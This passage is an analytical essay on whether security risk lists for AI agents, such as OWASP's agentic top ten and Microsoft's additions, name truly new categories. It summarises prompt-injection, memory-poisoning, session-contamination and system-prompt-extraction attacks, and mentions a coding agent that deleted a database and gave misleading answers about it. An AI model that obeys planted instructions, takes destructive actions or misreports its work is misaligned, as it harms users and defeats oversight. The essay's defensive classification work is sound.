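The idea that vulnerability can arise from a relationship dates back at least to 1985, when the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people are vulnerable to particular others, who therefore have special responsibilities towards them. Vulnerability is also a condition that makes other harms more likely, rather than a harm in itself. Reliance does require a somewhat different remedy, because it develops after users sign up and can affect anyone. A provider can't identify it by checking ages at sign-up,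 so it would have to watch for reliance over time and make it easy for users to take their records to a competitor. The wider definition of vulnerability that Jenkins and colleagues suggest would cover this, so a separate category seems unnecessary.

### Counting the new entries

Security organisations have already published lists of the risks of AI agents. When OWASP released its ten main risks in December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) stated that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever". Security Boulevard's article on the release, *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025), judged that none of the ten was "particularly novel". The examples in the table are from Sotiropoulos's slides.

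| OWASP's entry | Example | Nearest older concept |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send the conversation to an outsider | Confused deputy |
| Tool misuse | An attacker tricks an agent told to "clean old items" into deleting valid records | Confused deputy |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A minor agent inherits a powerful access token | Privilege escalation |
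| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool returns text that steers the agent | Supply-chain attack |
| Unexpected code execution | An agent runs a script that a web page told it to download | Remote code execution |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text changes an assistant's answers weeks later | Data integrity |
| Insecure communication between agents | A fake agent registers with a copied description | Spoofing |
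| Cascading failures | A false alert shuts down a network | Systemic risk |
| Exploitation of human trust | An assistant says a fraudulent payment has passed its checks | Social engineering |
| Rogue agents | A coding agent deletes a database and gives misleading answers about it | Insider threat |

Security Boulevard was nearly right by the test for a new category. Eight of the ten categories are old security problems in a new setting, and cascading failure comes from other fields. "Rogue agents" is the most plausibly new, because an agent can go wrong without any attacker. Sotiropoulos compares such agents to insider threats, but an employer can't deter an agent with dismissal or prosecution as it can a dishonest employee, and only the developer can retrain the agent's model.

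AI safety researchers already use the term misalignment for agents that misbehave without being attacked, so security engineers don't need a new name for it. OWASP's entry would be useful if it covered only these agents, but it also includes agents that an attacker has compromised.

The next table extends the count to OWASP's longer guide, also from December 2025, and to the categories that Microsoft added in June 2026. Another analyst might reasonably classify one or two entries differently.

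| List | Entries | Old security problem in a new setting | Borrowed from another field | New with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ten main risks | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| OWASP's longer guide | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft's additions | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

OWASP describes the threats in its guide as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats", and connects at least seven of the 17 to entries on its earlier list for language models. Misalignment, which the guide calls "misaligned and deceptive behaviors", is again the only one that passes the test. The guide is not entirely consistent about what counts as new. OWASP says it added no new threat for supply chains because the earlier list covers them, but supply chain compromise is number 17 in the guide's table.

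Microsoft explicitly calls one of its seven additions novel. In this attack, someone uses instructions in ordinary language, instead of malicious code, to corrupt a tool or plug-in that agents use. But Microsoft's remedies are mostly the usual ones for software: list every component, verify signatures and fix version numbers. It even advises engineers to treat tool descriptions as code. In another addition, one agent exaggerates its permissions to a second agent, which Microsoft compares to the confused deputy problem.

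Of the seven, session context contamination is probably the strongest candidate for a new category of risk. In this attack, someone introduces information early in a long task to bias later steps. As with a compositional privacy harm, each step may look fine on its own, so defenders have to examine the whole session, which Microsoft reports most of the systems it tested could not do. But security engineers were looking for slow attacks spread over many small steps well before agents existed.

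Others want to extend STRIDE, a checklist of threats that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025) proposes adding "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding", and places seven of 25 OWASP threats under these, which leaves 18 under the original six categories.

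Lack of accountability is different from repudiation, since even a good log doesn't make anyone responsible for an agent. The remedy is for managers to give the agent an owner, but companies had systems without owners before they had agents. Misunderstanding is a less useful category, because it covers both agents that lack context and agents that an attacker has misled, and these need different remedies. Novack works for Aiceberg, which sells explainable AI, and explainability is central to the article's advice. Several of the other remedies the article recommends for "novel" threats, such as restricting privileges and requiring human approval, are long established.

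Academic surveys also use both old categories and new language. Kim and colleagues see agents' security as fundamentally different, but they sort their seven kinds of risk under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional aims of computer security. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the risks it surveys are not exclusive to agents, but that agents make them more severe and more likely to cascade.

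### What names do to research and practice

A new name can correct a mistaken priority even if it fails the test. Microsoft gives the example of a system that reveals its internal instructions. With a chatbot, the result is mostly embarrassment, but an agent may also reveal which tools it has and when it asks for approval, which an attacker can use to plan the next step. Microsoft says that many of its most damaging test attacks depended on such details, and that testers often got them just by asking. Someone who classed this as "information disclosure" might well have given it a low priority.

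But whether a failure is new is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Microsoft's testers spent a year attacking agents to find their weaknesses, and they exploited the bypassing of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Microsoft had classed this as an existing problem in 2025. It gives no counts, so the size of the gap between this and other failures is unknown. News coverage can draw attention to new failures instead. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced an overview of both novel and existing failures, but the press report *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025) led with "at least 10 new broad classes".

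Too many names for risks can also make past incidents harder to find. An attacker once inserted an instruction into Amazon's coding agent Q to wipe users' systems, though it did not work as intended. OWASP's list of ten main risks uses this as an example of tool misuse, but its longer guide, released in the same month, classes it as a supply chain attack. The list puts the Replit database deletion under rogue agents, the guide puts it under supply chain attacks, and Abuadbba and colleagues class it as a failure of cognition. An engineer who searches for past incidents under one heading could miss both cases.

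The name of a risk may suggest a remedy that doesn't exist. The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. The analogy explains the attack well, but a developer who takes it too literally may expect a complete fix. Developers can protect a database from SQL injection by separating instructions from data, and language models lack that separation.

Keeping an old name for a risk also has drawbacks, mainly when it leads the wrong people to handle the problem. If a company describes a misaligned agent only as a failure of access control, its engineers will restrict the agent, but nobody will ask the developer to correct the model. If regulators treat the insurance example only as secondary use, they may examine the chatbot's operator and overlook how the insurer's software uses indirect signs of a protected diagnosis.

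List-makers can reduce the disadvantages on both sides by naming the nearest older concept in every new entry and stating what has changed. Microsoft, for example, compares false claims between agents to the confused deputy, and adds that the attacker now uses natural language instead of system calls. An engineer who reads that entry can look up capabilities, the remedy Hardy proposed in 1988. List-makers can also merge categories later. In 2021, OWASP moved cross-site scripting, long a separate entry on its list of website risks, into the same category as SQL injection.
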